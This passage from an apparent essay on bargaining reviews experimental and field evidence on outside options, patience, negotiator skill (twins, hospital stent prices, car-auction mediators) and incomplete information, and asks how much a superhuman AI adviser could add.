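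The same project included games in which players got nothing if they left, but each had contributed 20 or 60 units to the cake. In standard theory these contributions have no effect, because neither player can take them back. But when players had earned their contributions, a responder who brought 20 and faced a proposer who brought 60 got only 34% of the cake. In every other pairing, responders got between 45% and 49%, even when they had brought three times as much as the proposer. One explanation from Brekke and colleagues is that proposers favour proportional division when they have contributed more and equal division when they have contributed less. Responders may then give in because they fear the talks will collapse.

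### Five minutes to divide 150 hens

Making people take turns may itself push them towards the outcomes the theory predicts. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, removed this rule. They gave pairs of students in Paris and Tokyo five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens. The students could chat, and could make or withdraw proposals whenever they liked. Each earned money from the eggs, and each had a fallback allocation of hens if they didn't agree. The eggs per hen, taxes and fallbacks varied across 12 bargaining situations.

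The students most often agreed to divide the money equally. This contradicts one of Nash's conditions, that changing the units in which one side's utility is measured doesn't change the agreement. Suppose two farmers are dividing 150 hens, and neither gets anything without a deal. Each hen will lay two eggs for the first farmer but only one for the second. If both care only about money, Nash's rule gives each of them 75 hens, so the first earns twice as much as the second. To earn the same, the first has to take 50 hens and the second 100. The students' agreements fitted Nash's other conditions reasonably well, but his full solution predicted them poorly.

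In 5 of the 12 situations, an even split left one player worse off than no deal, yet a significant fraction of student pairs still chose it. This became rare where that player would have lost 62% or more of the fallback payoff. In the other situations, the loss was at most 44%. The experiment included no losses between these figures, so it can't show how large a loss makes people stop accepting an even split.

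The average participant in Paris earned about €11 from 10 or more rounds of bargaining, so most of the students who accepted a loss by splitting equally probably gave up well under a euro each time. An owner who would lose 10 million by splitting equally has a much stronger reason to look at her alternatives.

Deal-me-out was nearly as common as equal division and came closest to the agreements on average. The two rules differ only when one player's fallback is worth more to them than an equal split. In those cases, most agreements other than equal division gave both players at least their fallback, so fallbacks still mattered, though less than in the theory. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, likewise found that people took too little advantage of a strong position, even when they had earned it.

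Other experiments show a gradual response to alternatives instead of a sharp threshold. Hennig-Schmidt, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric outside options in ultimatum bargaining*, studied games with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Proposers and responders both demanded more as their own outside options improved. Equal splits became less common, and responders refused more offers when the two options were very unequal. A selfish proposer should consider only what the responder could get elsewhere, but these proposers apparently thought their own option also entitled them to more.

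### Why better benefits did not raise Austrian wages

Wages provide a test with much more at stake. A standard model assumes that employers and workers split their surplus according to Nash's weighted rule:

wage = (1 − *a*) × value of being without a job + *a* × value of the worker's output.

Here *a* is the worker's share of the surplus. The formula is the same as the one for the price of the company, with different labels. If unemployment benefits rise, being without a job becomes less bad, so the wage should rise too. But a dollar of extra benefit raises the value of being without a job by less than a dollar, because most people who lose a job eventually find another.

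Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2018), in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, tested this with four large Austrian reforms, in 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001. Each reform raised the unemployment benefits available to some workers but not others, so they could compare how wages changed for employed workers in the two groups. A better fallback should have helped workers even while they kept their jobs. Austria also pays benefits to people who resign, after a waiting period.

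When reforms raised workers' potential benefits, wages rose by less than one cent for every extra dollar, whereas the Nash model predicted a rise of 24 to 48 cents. The result also held for workers with low wages, those likely to be unemployed for a long time, and those who had recently been unemployed.

The formula can produce such a small effect if workers get nearly the whole surplus, so that *a* is close to 1. But then an extra dollar of output per worker should raise wages by almost a dollar. Other studies find a much smaller rise, which implies that workers get only about a tenth of the surplus. So no single value of *a* can explain both results.

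The outside option principle offers a better explanation. Austrian benefits replace only a little over half of take-home pay, so most employees are much better off working than unemployed, and a threat to quit isn't credible either before or after a modest increase in benefits. In *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain* (2008), Robert Hall and Paul Milgrom extended Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky's argument about strikes to wages in general. In their model, a worker and an employer who disagree usually threaten to keep arguing rather than to separate, so unemployment has little effect on the wage.

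It is also possible that most of these workers didn't bargain at all. Many employers set a wage and let applicants take it or leave it, and collective agreements set minimum pay for nearly all private-sector workers in Austria. A worker with a better fallback might then have nobody to negotiate with. This would explain why even recently unemployed workers saw no effect. The explanation based on credible threats has difficulty accounting for that result, because if leaving is a serious alternative for anyone, it should be for people with low wages.

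The evidence doesn't settle which of these explanations is right, and both may be partly true. It does count heavily against the common practice of using unemployment as the disagreement point in Nash's formula, but much less against the broader view that alternatives matter, because unemployment is a poor alternative for most people with a job.

### Why a job offer can succeed where benefits fail

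An offer from another employer is different, because it can be better than the worker's present job. Sydnee Caldwell and Nikolaj Harmon studied the effect of such offers in *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages* (2019), using Danish records of workers and employers. Good workers attract more offers and would earn more anyway, so comparing people with and without offers would have been misleading. Caldwell and Harmon therefore looked at where each worker's former colleagues had gone. When those colleagues' new employers were hiring, the worker was more likely to hear about openings there.

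Workers with these connections moved to new jobs more often and saw their wages grow faster. It took a smaller improvement in their opportunities to raise their pay than to make them move, as we would expect if employers sometimes raise wages to keep people who could leave. The method is indirect, because the records show who hired former colleagues but don't cover salary negotiations. Still, it isolates the value of alternatives much better than a simple comparison of wages.

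The Austrian and Danish findings are compatible. For most workers, slightly higher unemployment benefits are like a rival bid that rises from 45 to 50 million when the company would sell for 80 anyway, while a good job offer is like a bid of 85. Anyone helping a worker prepare for a pay negotiation would therefore do better to help her find another employer than to calculate her benefits more accurately.

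### Patience in people and in language models

Patience is harder to test than alternatives, since the experimenter has to make waiting reduce one person's payoff more than the other's. Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth did this in *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining* (1989) by shrinking the two players' payoffs at different rates. Opening offers were generally closer to an equal split than the theory predicted. About four in five counteroffers asked for less money than the player had just refused, because the payoffs had shrunk in the meantime. These players apparently disliked getting the smaller share of an unequal deal more than they disliked losing money.

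A language model might follow the theory more closely, since it was trained on text about bargaining and doesn't need the money. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargained over an item. That model is several generations old, so the results don't show how well current systems bargain. In the games that tested Rubinstein's formula, both copies were given the seller's cost and the buyer's value, and the seller made the first offer. The cost was always $1,000, and the value ranged from $1,000 to $2,900.

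If both sides are equally patient, Rubinstein's formula gives the seller the same share of the surplus however large the surplus is. The seller's share was roughly constant once the buyer's value reached $2,000. Deng and colleagues then inferred a discount factor from that share. When they told both agents to close the deal quickly, the seller got about 78% of the surplus, which implies a discount factor of 0.28. The seller's share fell to 63% when they told both to be patient, which implies a factor of 0.59. In the sale of the company, these shares would give prices of about 91 million and 85 million.

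The match with the theory doesn't confirm its formula, because any seller's share between one half and the whole surplus implies some discount factor. The agents also lost nothing by waiting, since the sum never shrank and time pressure appeared only in their instructions. The seller's advantage might instead come from anchoring, by naming a high price to a buyer in a hurry. The experiment always changed both agents' patience together. A better test would make only one agent impatient and see whether the other gained.

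The advantage also depended on what each side knew. When both agents were in a hurry but only the buyer knew both limits, the average price was close to an even split. In separate games where neither knew the other's limit, the agents reached about 92% of possible deals, at prices fairly near the middle. They bargained sensibly, but we can't conclude that they were using Rubinstein's reasoning.

### When alternatives bind and when fairness replaces them

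An alternative influences a deal most reliably when it is better than the terms its owner would otherwise accept and the owner can take it immediately. A rival's possible bid of 85 million next year is like the proposer's option in Oslo, which the other side largely ignored. Even a strong alternative helps only if its owner is willing to use it, and some responders in Oslo accepted less than they could have had by leaving.

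When neither side has an alternative good enough to affect the bargain, people often choose an equal split, even where differences in patience should have produced an unequal one. This limits how much negotiating skill can change the split, as well as how much the theory can explain. A buyer who thinks half is fair may reject a clever argument for giving the seller 60% as firmly as he would reject a threat to delay.

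But the experiments make an equal split unusually easy to find, because both players usually know how much there is to divide and what each will earn. In the sale of the company, the buyer doesn't know that the owner would accept 60 million, and she doesn't know that he would pay 100 million. Neither will reveal their limit, so they can't agree to meet halfway between the two. They have to argue about fairness using things both can see, such as the company's profits, the prices of similar firms or the money she has invested in it.

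These standards can give very different prices. Suppose similar companies have sold for eight times their annual profits, which implies a price of 76 million, while the owner has invested 88 million over the years. She will probably think her investment matters, and the buyer will probably prefer the comparison with other companies. An adviser can help her find a standard that favours her and that the buyer might also accept. The theory based on alternatives and patience doesn't account for this work, though it could be worth several million to her. The buyer's adviser can do the same for him. Whichever standard they use, the price can't fall below what the owner could really get from somebody else unless she is willing to accept less.

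## How much results differ from one negotiator to another

If skill changes prices, some people should consistently get better deals than others when they bargain from the same position. One good deal doesn't show this, because an owner who sells for 88 million instead of 80 may have bargained well, met a weak buyer or had a lucky day. Researchers try to separate these explanations by having the same people negotiate several times with different partners.

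### The same people with different partners

Suppose Anna and Beth each play the owner of the company in a classroom exercise, and each negotiates once with Carl and once with Dan. The table gives two invented sets of prices, in millions.

| Sale | If some people are better negotiators | If only the pairing matters |
|---|---|---|
| Anna to Carl | 84 | 84 |
| Anna to Dan | 80 | 76 |
| Beth to Carl | 80 | 76 |
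| Beth to Dan | 76 | 84 |

In the middle column, Anna gets 4 million more than Beth from either buyer, and Carl pays 4 million more than Dan to either seller. Individual differences explain all of the variation in price, half of it through the sellers and half through the buyers. In the right-hand column, everyone averages 80, so nobody is better overall. Anna does well against Carl and badly against Dan, while Beth does the opposite.

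Hillary Anger Elfenbein, who studies organisational behaviour at Washington University in St. Louis, and four colleagues used this approach in 2008. They attributed 46% of the variation in the value of the deals people got to individual differences. Their method separates how much a person tends to win from how much that person's partners tend to win. The 46% includes both effects and covers the negotiators on both sides, so a negotiator who improved her own skill could affect only part of it.

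The figure is still high, considering that researchers had nearly given up on the idea that some people are consistently better negotiators. Thompson (1990), in *Negotiation behavior and outcomes*, concluded that personality and individual differences seem to play a minimal role in bargaining. But studies of individual differences usually tested whether a particular trait, such as extraversion, predicted results. A study that tested the wrong trait would find nothing, even if some people were better negotiators. Elfenbein's team measured consistency directly, so they didn't have to guess its cause first.

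The researchers found few causes for these differences. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management and Negotiation*, people scored higher if they believed that negotiators can improve, or if they cared most about their own results. Gender, ethnic background and looks had little to do with scores. Highly intelligent people created more value but claimed slightly less of it for themselves, so intelligence made no significant difference to their scores. In the earlier example about payment and the owner's stay, a clever owner might spot the trade that raises both sides from 50 points to 80, and then accept a lower price in return. Bruce Barry and Raymond Friedman had found in 1998 that very smart negotiators did no better than others at dividing the gains.

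Later work suggests that traits are more useful for predicting results. Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein, in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, combined the results of many studies and found that all three predicted outcomes. But a trait can predict outcomes only weakly, and in *Individual differences in negotiation* (2021), Elfenbein still described the evidence on such differences as "relatively weak". She thinks researchers have paid too little attention to how two negotiators affect each other, since people respond differently to the same behaviour.

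A negotiator's role can matter as well as their partner. The Program on Negotiation describes a simulation in which sellers who were sensitive to slights were twice as likely as others to break off talks when a deal would have helped both sides. Equally sensitive buyers didn't overreact. Averaging over both roles would have understated the trait's importance for sellers.

### Twins haggling over furniture

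The effect shown in the right-hand column of the table is hard to detect in practice. If Anna gets an unusually good price from Carl, the reason may be the particular pairing, or it may be chance. Asking them to negotiate again wouldn't settle which, because they would remember the first time.

Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018), in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, got round this by using twins as stand-ins for each other. They recruited 124 pairs at a twins festival in Twinsburg, Ohio. According to *Twin peeks* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2018), four sets of twins at a time split up between two tents, where half sold fictional used furniture to the others. Participants won between $1 and $20 depending on how well they did, and 5% of the negotiations ended without a deal. While one twin bargained with a stranger,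 the other bargained with the stranger's twin. If Anna does unusually well against Carl, and her sister does unusually well against his brother, the pairing explains their results better than luck does.

Twins got similar results to each other, as we would expect if some people are better negotiators than others. But who was paired with whom explained more of the variation in economic results than individual differences did. For people's feelings about the negotiation, individual differences explained more than twice as much as the pairings.

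Elfenbein commented, "Maybe there is no one best negotiator." That goes a little beyond the evidence, since the twins' similar results suggest that some people do better in general. Her practical advice to choose whom to send according to whom they will face is easier to defend. The contrast with the 2008 study may also be partly due to the task. The furniture sale only involved dividing a sum, while the earlier exercise also rewarded people who could enlarge it.

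A person can behave very consistently and still get uneven results. For example, someone who always opens high will do well against some opponents and drive others away. Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft (2023), in *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners*, had people in groups of four negotiate with each of the others in turn, and recorded their behaviour. People behaved much the same way with every partner, though partners also had a moderate influence.

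### What hospitals pay for the same stent

A prize of up to $20 gives people little reason to bargain hard, and large organisations can hire professional negotiators. Grennan (2014), in *Bargaining Ability and Competitive Advantage*, studied what 96 American hospitals paid between January 2004 and June 2007 for coronary stents, small metal tubes that hold blocked arteries open. Hospitals paid different prices for the same stent from the same manufacturer. Insurers' payments didn't depend on whose stent the doctor used, so a hospital kept whatever it saved by bargaining.

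A hospital might pay more because its doctors like that stent better, or because it bargains less well. To separate the two, Grennan used the doctors' choices to estimate each stent's *added value* to each hospital. This is the surplus from buying the stent, given the other stents that the hospital could use instead. He then fitted the formula

price = cost + supplier's ratio × added value.

This formula has the same form as the one for the company's price, with the supplier's ratio in place of the seller's share. Grennan calls whatever determines this ratio "bargaining ability". He attributes 79% of the variation in price across hospitals buying the same stent to differences in bargaining ability, and the rest to differences in added value.

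The percentage is easier to judge in dollars. In September 2005, hospitals paid an average of $2,508 for one of the two drug-eluting stents, the newer and more expensive type. Its added value averaged $4,298 and the supplier's ratio averaged 0.35. The ratio's standard deviation, which measures how far hospitals typically were from the average, was 0.08. One standard deviation was therefore worth

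0.08 × $4,298 = $344,

or about 14% of the price. A hospital that bought 500 of these stents a year and did one standard deviation better than average would save $172,000.

Not all of this variation comes from the hospital. Over the whole period, Grennan finds that 29% of the variation in bargaining ability came from firms that did consistently well or badly, 36% from particular pairs of hospital and manufacturer, and 35% from changes within a pair over time. The large share from pairs is consistent with the twins study, although a hospital and a manufacturer can have a special relationship for reasons other than rapport.

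Grennan's estimates also show roughly what a consistently good hospital gained. On his scale, the best hospital scores 100, the average is 65 and the worst scores 40, with a standard deviation of 11. This stent's manufacturer scores 35, so its ratio is 35 / (35 + 65), or 0.35, against an average hospital, 0.26 against the best and 0.47 against the worst. If all three hospitals valued the stent equally, the best would pay about $390 less than the average hospital and the worst about $500 more. Most hospitals were much closer together, and one standard deviation in this consistent ability was worth only $150 to $190 per stent.

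### Skill, or everything the model leaves out

Grennan attributes every price difference that demand can't explain to bargaining ability, without observing anyone bargaining. He concedes that this unexplained difference could simply be "a measure of our ignorance".

He gives several reasons to think it is more than that. The model lets each hospital value each stent differently and has a separate error term for demand, so the doctors' preferences are less likely to end up in the estimate of ability. Some hospitals also got better deals from several manufacturers over several years, so the estimates aren't random. And when he assumed that 90% of the unexplained variation came from differences in cost, the typical spread in the supplier's ratio fell only from 0.07 to 0.06.

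This is good evidence that the 79% isn't noise, but weaker evidence that it reflects skill. As Grennan points out, a hospital may pay less because its administrators care more about price than its doctors do, or because a larger hospital group negotiates for it. He also found that a hospital's bargaining ability over an older bare-metal stent was about 5% higher for each extra percentage point of that stent's market share within the hospital. Administrators who can steer doctors towards another brand have a better alternative, which helps them regardless of their negotiating skill.

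The model also leaves out patience and resolve. Nobody in it loses anything by waiting, and everyone knows everyone else's limits. If one hospital could manage without a contract for a month and another couldn't, the difference would show up as bargaining ability. Supporters of all three views of bargaining could therefore argue that their view explains part of the 79%.

The best evidence that hospitals can learn to bargain is that their ability relative to manufacturers rose every year, and rose fastest among those with the worst deals. It grew by about 11% a year at the tenth percentile, compared with about 4% at the ninetieth. Grennan interprets this as learning, although he can't observe what the hospitals learned. It suggests that weak negotiators can catch up with good ones, but is much weaker evidence of how far the good ones could still improve.

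### Used cars and the people on the telephone

American dealers buy used cars at wholesale auctions. If the highest bid is below the seller's secret minimum, the bidder and the seller bargain through an auction-house employee. Neither knows the other's limit, so they have no agreed surplus to divide. Larsen and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information*, therefore measured *bargaining power* by comparing each side's result with what it would get under a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A side scores 100% if it does as well as it would by making such an offer, and 0% if it does only as well as it would by receiving one.

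Suppose a seller would gain $2,000 on average by making the final offer and $500 by receiving it. If she actually gains $1,400, that is $900 more than the lower figure, out of a possible $1,500, so her bargaining power is 60%.

Using records of 131,443 cars, Larsen and Zhang estimated 64% for the buyers and 62% for the sellers, which were large companies such as banks and rental firms. The two figures can add up to more than 100% because a final offer made without knowing the other side's limit loses some deals that haggling would save.

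When the seller was a car manufacturer, its bargaining power was over 90% and the buyers' was only 4%. Dealers are presumably just as skilled at bargaining when a manufacturer is selling. Larsen and Zhang attribute at least part of the gap to the greater number of dealers competing for those cars, as the view based on alternatives would predict.

Results differ more among the employees who carry the offers back and forth. In *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, Larsen, Lu and Zhang (2021) compared 119 of these mediators across 78,950 negotiations. The mediator telephones the seller to report the highest bid, and the seller can accept, make a counteroffer or quit. If the seller makes a counteroffer, the mediator telephones the buyer, who has the same choices. A mediator a quarter of the way up the ranking closed a deal in 41% of negotiations, compared with 75% for one three quarters of the way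 up.

Better mediators got slightly easier cases, which explains part of that gap. After adjusting for the car, the date, the auction results and the identities of the buyer and seller, Larsen and colleagues still found a gap of at least 22 percentage points. (Their summary describes the stronger mediator as 22% "more likely" to close a deal, which would be a smaller gap, but their calculation implies percentage points.) Chance is unlikely to explain the result, because the gap was only about 6 points when they shuffled the results randomly among the mediators.

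The top third of mediators got an agreement in the first round 67% of the time, compared with 34% for the bottom third. After a first refusal, talks were less likely to continue under the top third, so their success didn't come from keeping people talking. If the bottom third had matched the top third in the first round alone, their overall success rate would have risen from about 47% to 73%.

These mediators are the closest human equivalent in this evidence to an AI that can only advise. They couldn't buy the car, change anyone's alternatives or commit either side to anything, but which mediator made the calls had a large effect on whether the car sold. In the sale of the company, raising the probability of a deal by 22 percentage points would be worth 4.4 million to an owner who expects to gain 20 million from one. But unlike a mediator, the owner's adviser hears from only one side. The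 deals that a strong mediator saves may also be worth less than the average deal. Larsen and colleagues' estimates suggest that strong mediators saved valuable sales, especially for large sellers, but they are too imprecise to rule out that most of these sales brought little gain.

Mediators had no detectable effect on prices. The auction house wanted as many sales as possible at any price, so the mediators had no reason to push the price either way. We therefore can't tell from this result whether their talk could have changed the split.

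### Why a large share can mean a small effect

The 46% and the 79% measure how much of the variation in results comes from one cause, not how much a better negotiator would gain.

If the four prices in the middle column of the first table had been 80.4, 80, 80 and 79.6 million, individual differences would still explain all of the variation, and the sellers would still account for half of it. But Anna's advantage over Beth would be 400,000 instead of 4 million. A company choosing between them would care about the size of that advantage, which the percentages don't measure.

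Shares of variation also exaggerate the larger of two causes, because variance is an average of squared distances. For the drug-eluting stent, one standard deviation in bargaining ability moves the price by $344. One standard deviation in added value ($463) moves it by about $162 at the average ratio. The first effect is roughly twice the second, but its square is four and a half times as large, so it accounts for about 82% of the total variance. A figure such as 79% therefore means ability moves the price about twice as much as demand does, though most readers would probably guess four times.

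The share of price variation that bargaining ability explains also depends on what else varies. Grennan compared hospitals that bought the same stent. If he had pooled it with an older bare-metal stent that cost $1,006 on average, most of the variation in price would have come from the difference between the products. A rough calculation from his figures suggests that bargaining ability would then have explained only about an eighth of the variation, although a better negotiator would still have saved as many dollars on each stent.

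Skill is worth less in a narrower zone. If the company's zone runs from 60 million to 100 million, a standard deviation of 0.08 in the seller's share would be worth 3.2 million, or 4% of an 80 million price. If the zone runs from 78 million to 82 million, it would be worth only 320,000. For the stent, it is worth as much as 14% of the price, because the surplus is larger than the price itself. Yet even in the company's narrow zone, skill would explain all of the variation in price if a hundred owners sold identical companies and differed only in skill.

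### Beyond the best human

Even the hospital that bargained best left the manufacturer with about 26% of the added value, or roughly $1,100 per stent. A perfect negotiator could have gained at most that much more. Grennan's data don't show whether any of it was available, because no hospital bargained consistently well enough to test this. The manufacturer might have accepted $300 less from a better negotiator, or it might have refused and sold its stents elsewhere.

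As the examples of chess and noughts and crosses suggested, the differences between human negotiators are a poor guide to how much room there is for improvement. Negotiators could all get similar results and still fall well short of what is possible, or their results could vary widely only because many of them are bad at something the best already do almost as well as it can be done.

Extending a trend beyond the human range is also risky. In the 2008 study, highly intelligent people claimed slightly less than others. Extending that result would lead to the implausible conclusion that a superhuman system would give everything away. The participants were fairly similar in ability, and some may have been clever without caring much about winning. An adviser can combine abilities and aims that seldom go together in one person, such as finding every useful trade and insisting on a good share of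 the gains.

The importance of pairings might even help such an adviser. People behave much the same way with every partner, which helps them against some and hurts them against others. A system that could recognise its client's type of opponent might suggest a different approach each time. In the right-hand column of the first table, Anna and Beth both average 80 million, so a study would find no difference in skill between them. If an adviser could teach Anna to handle Dan the way Beth does, she would get 84 million from both buyers. Whether she could learn this depends on why Beth does well with him. Anna could copy a better opening offer much more easily than a temperament that Dan happens to like.

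## What it is worth to know the other side's limit

A superhuman adviser's most obvious advantage over a human one would be its ability to work out the most the buyer would pay. It could study his accounts, his past takeovers, his loan terms and how quickly he answers each offer. If it worked out that he would pay up to 100 million, the owner would know something that even an excellent negotiator usually has to guess, though the value of knowing it would depend on what she could do with it.

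Economists often calculate this with a simple example. The seller's reservation price, called her cost, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and so is the buyer's, called his value. Each knows only their own figure, which reveals nothing about the other's. If one unit is 100 million, the owner of the company has a cost of 0.6 and her buyer has a value of 1. Half of all pairs have nothing to gain from a sale, because the cost is above the value. In the other half, the value exceeds the cost by 1/3 on average. The possible gains from trade therefore average 1/6 across all pairs, or 16.7 million.

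### Why some good deals always fail

To capture all of these gains, a bargaining procedure must produce a sale whenever the buyer values the thing more than the seller does. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no procedure can do this unless an outsider adds money or somebody has to take part at an expected loss. Their theorem applies when each side knows only its own limit, the possible ranges of the two limits overlap, and any figure within those ranges is possible.

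The theorem covers haggling, sealed bids and any other bargaining rules. Whatever the rules, we can imagine a trusted go-between who asks both sides for their limits and then bargains for each as they would have bargained themselves. If someone could gain by lying to the go-between, they could also have gained by bargaining differently. So we only need to study go-betweens to whom both sides have good reason to tell the truth.

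Honesty has to be paid for. A buyer with a value of 0.8 could pretend that it was 0.7 and get the terms meant for a less eager buyer, so the procedure has to leave him at least as much as he would gain by pretending. Each sale to a buyer with value v makes this pretence more attractive to every buyer with a higher value, and they make up a fraction 1 − v of all buyers. Each sale by a seller with cost c likewise tempts the fraction c of sellers whose costs are lower. Write d for the gap between value and cost, v − c. On average, a sale requires the two sides to keep (1 − v) + c, which equals 1 − d, but it creates a gain of only d. The sums work out only if

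average d ≥ 1 − average d,

so the average gap among completed sales has to be at least 1/2.

If every worthwhile sale went through, the average gap would be only 1/3. To cover the shortfall, an outsider would have to add an average of 1/6 per pair, as much as all the possible trade is worth.

Without a subsidy, the best solution is to give up the sales that gain least. If the two sides trade only when the gap is at least *g*, the average gap is (1 + 2*g*) / 3, which reaches 1/2 when *g* is 1/4. Then 9 pairs in 32 trade, so the total gain averages

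9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64, or about 0.141.

*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) reports that the two sides get 84% of the possible gains and lose the other 16%.

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a simple game that can achieve this total. Both sides submit a sealed price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. In the symmetric equilibrium, the seller asks for 2/3 of her cost plus 1/4, and the buyer offers 2/3 of his value plus 1/12. The owner with a cost of 60 million asks for 65 million, the buyer with a value of 100 million offers 75 million, and they trade at 70 million. If the company were worth only 80 million to him, he would offer 61.7 million and there would be no sale, although they could have gained 20 million between them. Each side's gain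 averages 9/128, or 0.070.

Even this result depends on both sides being committed to accept the outcome under the rules. Ausubel and colleagues point out that in 7 cases out of 32, the bids show that both sides could gain from a sale, but the rules forbid one. If the two sides expected to reopen the talks in such cases, they would bid differently from the start.

The theorem has less force when a deal is certain to be possible. If everyone knows that the owner would take 70 million and the buyer would pay 90 million, a fixed price of 80 million always works. Ausubel and colleagues also describe an exception where two people own a business together and one has to buy the other out. In the uniform example, the business can always go to the partner who values it more, as long as neither owns more than about 79%. A partner who doesn't know whether she will end up buying or selling has less reason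 to overstate or understate what the business is worth to her.

### Information with and without a final offer

We can now compare what a seller gains on average in four situations.

| Situation | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither knows the other's limit, and both submit sealed prices | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.141 |
| The seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing the buyer's value | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.125 |
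| Both know both limits and split the surplus evenly | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| The seller knows the buyer's value and makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 |

A seller who makes a final offer without knowing the buyer's limit does best to name a price halfway between her cost and 1. She sells half as often as she would if both sides knew each other's limits and split the surplus equally, but she gains twice as much per sale, so her average gain is 1/12 in both cases.

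Compared with sealed prices, information alone raises the seller's gain by about 19%, from 7.0 to 8.3 million in the company's units, and so does the power to make a final offer. Together they raise it to 16.7 million, about 2.4 times her gain with sealed prices. Knowing the buyer's limit therefore helps her greatly only if she can also commit to a final offer. An adviser might tell her the limit, but the buyer also has to believe that she would lose the sale rather than accept less.

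### A seller who keeps cutting her price

A seller will find it hard to make an offer final when a refusal gives them a reason to make another. The economist Ronald Coase noticed this problem in 1972, when he considered how a government might sell its land. Wolitzky (2024) explains the argument and the later proofs in *Lecture 12*, a set of MIT course notes.

Suppose everyone knows that the owner's limit is 60 million, but the buyer's could be anywhere from 60 to 100 million. If the owner could bind herself to one price, she would choose 80 million, sell half the time and gain 10 million on average. If she can't, she will want to try a lower price after he refuses, since a sale at 70 million is better than none. A buyer who would pay 90 million can predict this, so he refuses 80 million and waits. She has to open lower to persuade anyone to buy now, because she is competing with the price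 she would offer later.

The *Coase conjecture* is that when she can make offers very quickly, her opening price falls almost to the lowest value that the buyer might have. For the uniform example, Wolitzky gives an exact formula. If both sides have a discount factor of δ and s is the square root of 1 − δ, the seller's opening price takes her a fraction

s / (1 + s)

of the way from her own limit to the buyer's highest possible value. Her average gain is half of that fraction times the width of the range.

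| Discount factor from one offer to the next | Opening price (millions) | Owner's average gain (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no second chance) | 80 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 69.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.99 | 63.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.9999 | 60.4 | 0.2 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, only a buyer who values the company at more than about 96.4 million accepts the opening price of 63.6 million. The seller then cuts the price to 63.3 million and keeps cutting. An adviser that helped her reply in minutes instead of weeks would make this worse for her, because the buyer would lose less by waiting for the next cut.

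Information is worth more to this owner than the four-way comparison suggests. If she knew the buyer's value, she would learn nothing new from his refusals and would have no reason to keep cutting her price. If they then split the surplus evenly, she would gain 10 million on average instead of 1.8 million. She would still need some form of commitment to get much more than half.

The conjecture doesn't always hold. If everyone knows that the buyer would pay at least 70 million, the price won't fall below 70 million. If his value might be as low as her limit, the conjecture holds only if the buyer judges each new low price without regard to earlier ones. Wolitzky describes other equilibria where the owner cuts her price very slowly, because a faster cut would convince the buyer that the price was about to collapse. She can then earn almost as much as if she had bound herself.

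The logic of waiting for a lower price may be sound, but in laboratory experiments buyers and sellers follow it only partly. Chang, Kim and Lim (2022), in *Positive and Negative Selection in Bargaining*, report that most earlier experiments found opening prices well above even the best price for a seller who can commit to a single price. In their own experiment, prices fell from round to round when buyers had no outside option, but they started higher and fell more slowly than the theory predicts. Buyers also refused more offers than predicted, which offset the higher prices and left sellers' average profit close to the prediction.

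### Buyers who can go elsewhere

An outside option for the buyer can even help the seller. Simon Board and Marek Pycia showed in 2014 that if only the seller makes offers and every buyer could gain something by leaving, however little, she can charge the same price as if she had committed to it in advance. Fanning (2022) starts from this result in *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture*.

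To see why, suppose some buyers wait for a second offer. The seller will never set it low enough for the least interested of them to gain more than he would by leaving, so he would do better to leave immediately than to wait for no larger a gain. The same reasoning then applies to the next least interested buyer, and so on until nobody waits. Every buyer either accepts the first price or leaves, so the seller has no reason to lower the price.

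Fanning thinks this depends too heavily on the buyer never making an offer. In his model both sides name a price, and each has a small chance of being obstinate. As that chance shrinks, the outcome approaches that of a take-it-or-leave-it offer by the seller, but with a cap on her price. If her own cost is zero, the cap is either the least that any buyer could gain elsewhere or half the lowest value that any buyer might have, whichever is larger.

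Suppose again that the owner's limit is 60 million and the buyer's value could be anywhere up to 100 million, but the buyer could gain 10 million by buying another company instead. The cap is then 70 million. He accepts that price if the company is worth at least 80 million to him, and otherwise he leaves. The owner gains 5 million on average, compared with almost nothing under the Coase conjecture. Without the cap, she would charge 75 million and gain about 5.6 million on average. If the buyer's alternative might be worth almost nothing, the cap falls towards 60 million and the Coase conjecture holds again.

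This model also shows the value of learning the buyer's alternative. Suppose everyone knows that the company is worth 100 million to him, but the owner knows only that he could gain between 0 and 40 million elsewhere. Her best price is 80 million, which he accepts half the time, so she gains 10 million on average. If both sides knew his alternative, Fanning's result implies that she would still sell at 80 million when it was worth less than 20 million to him, and otherwise lower the price just enough to keep him. Her average gain would rise to 15 million. An adviser who could discover the buyer's alternative would therefore add up to 5 million, mostly by saving sales that she would have lost by asking too much.

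Chang and colleagues ran an experiment in which only the seller made offers, and found that sellers did not earn more when buyers had outside options. More than 15% of those buyers neither bought nor left after an offer, apparently because they hoped for a better one. This is evidence against Board and Pycia's prediction, which holds only if nearly everyone sees that waiting is pointless. It is less relevant to Fanning's prediction, since buyers in the experiment couldn't make counteroffers.

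### What car dealers lose by haggling

These examples assume a convenient range of limits. In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Larsen (2020) estimated how much real negotiators lose, using about 265,000 negotiations at wholesale car auctions like those where the mediators worked. About 35% of these talks failed. In roughly half or more of the failures, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. The two sides together lost between 12% and 23% of the possible gains.

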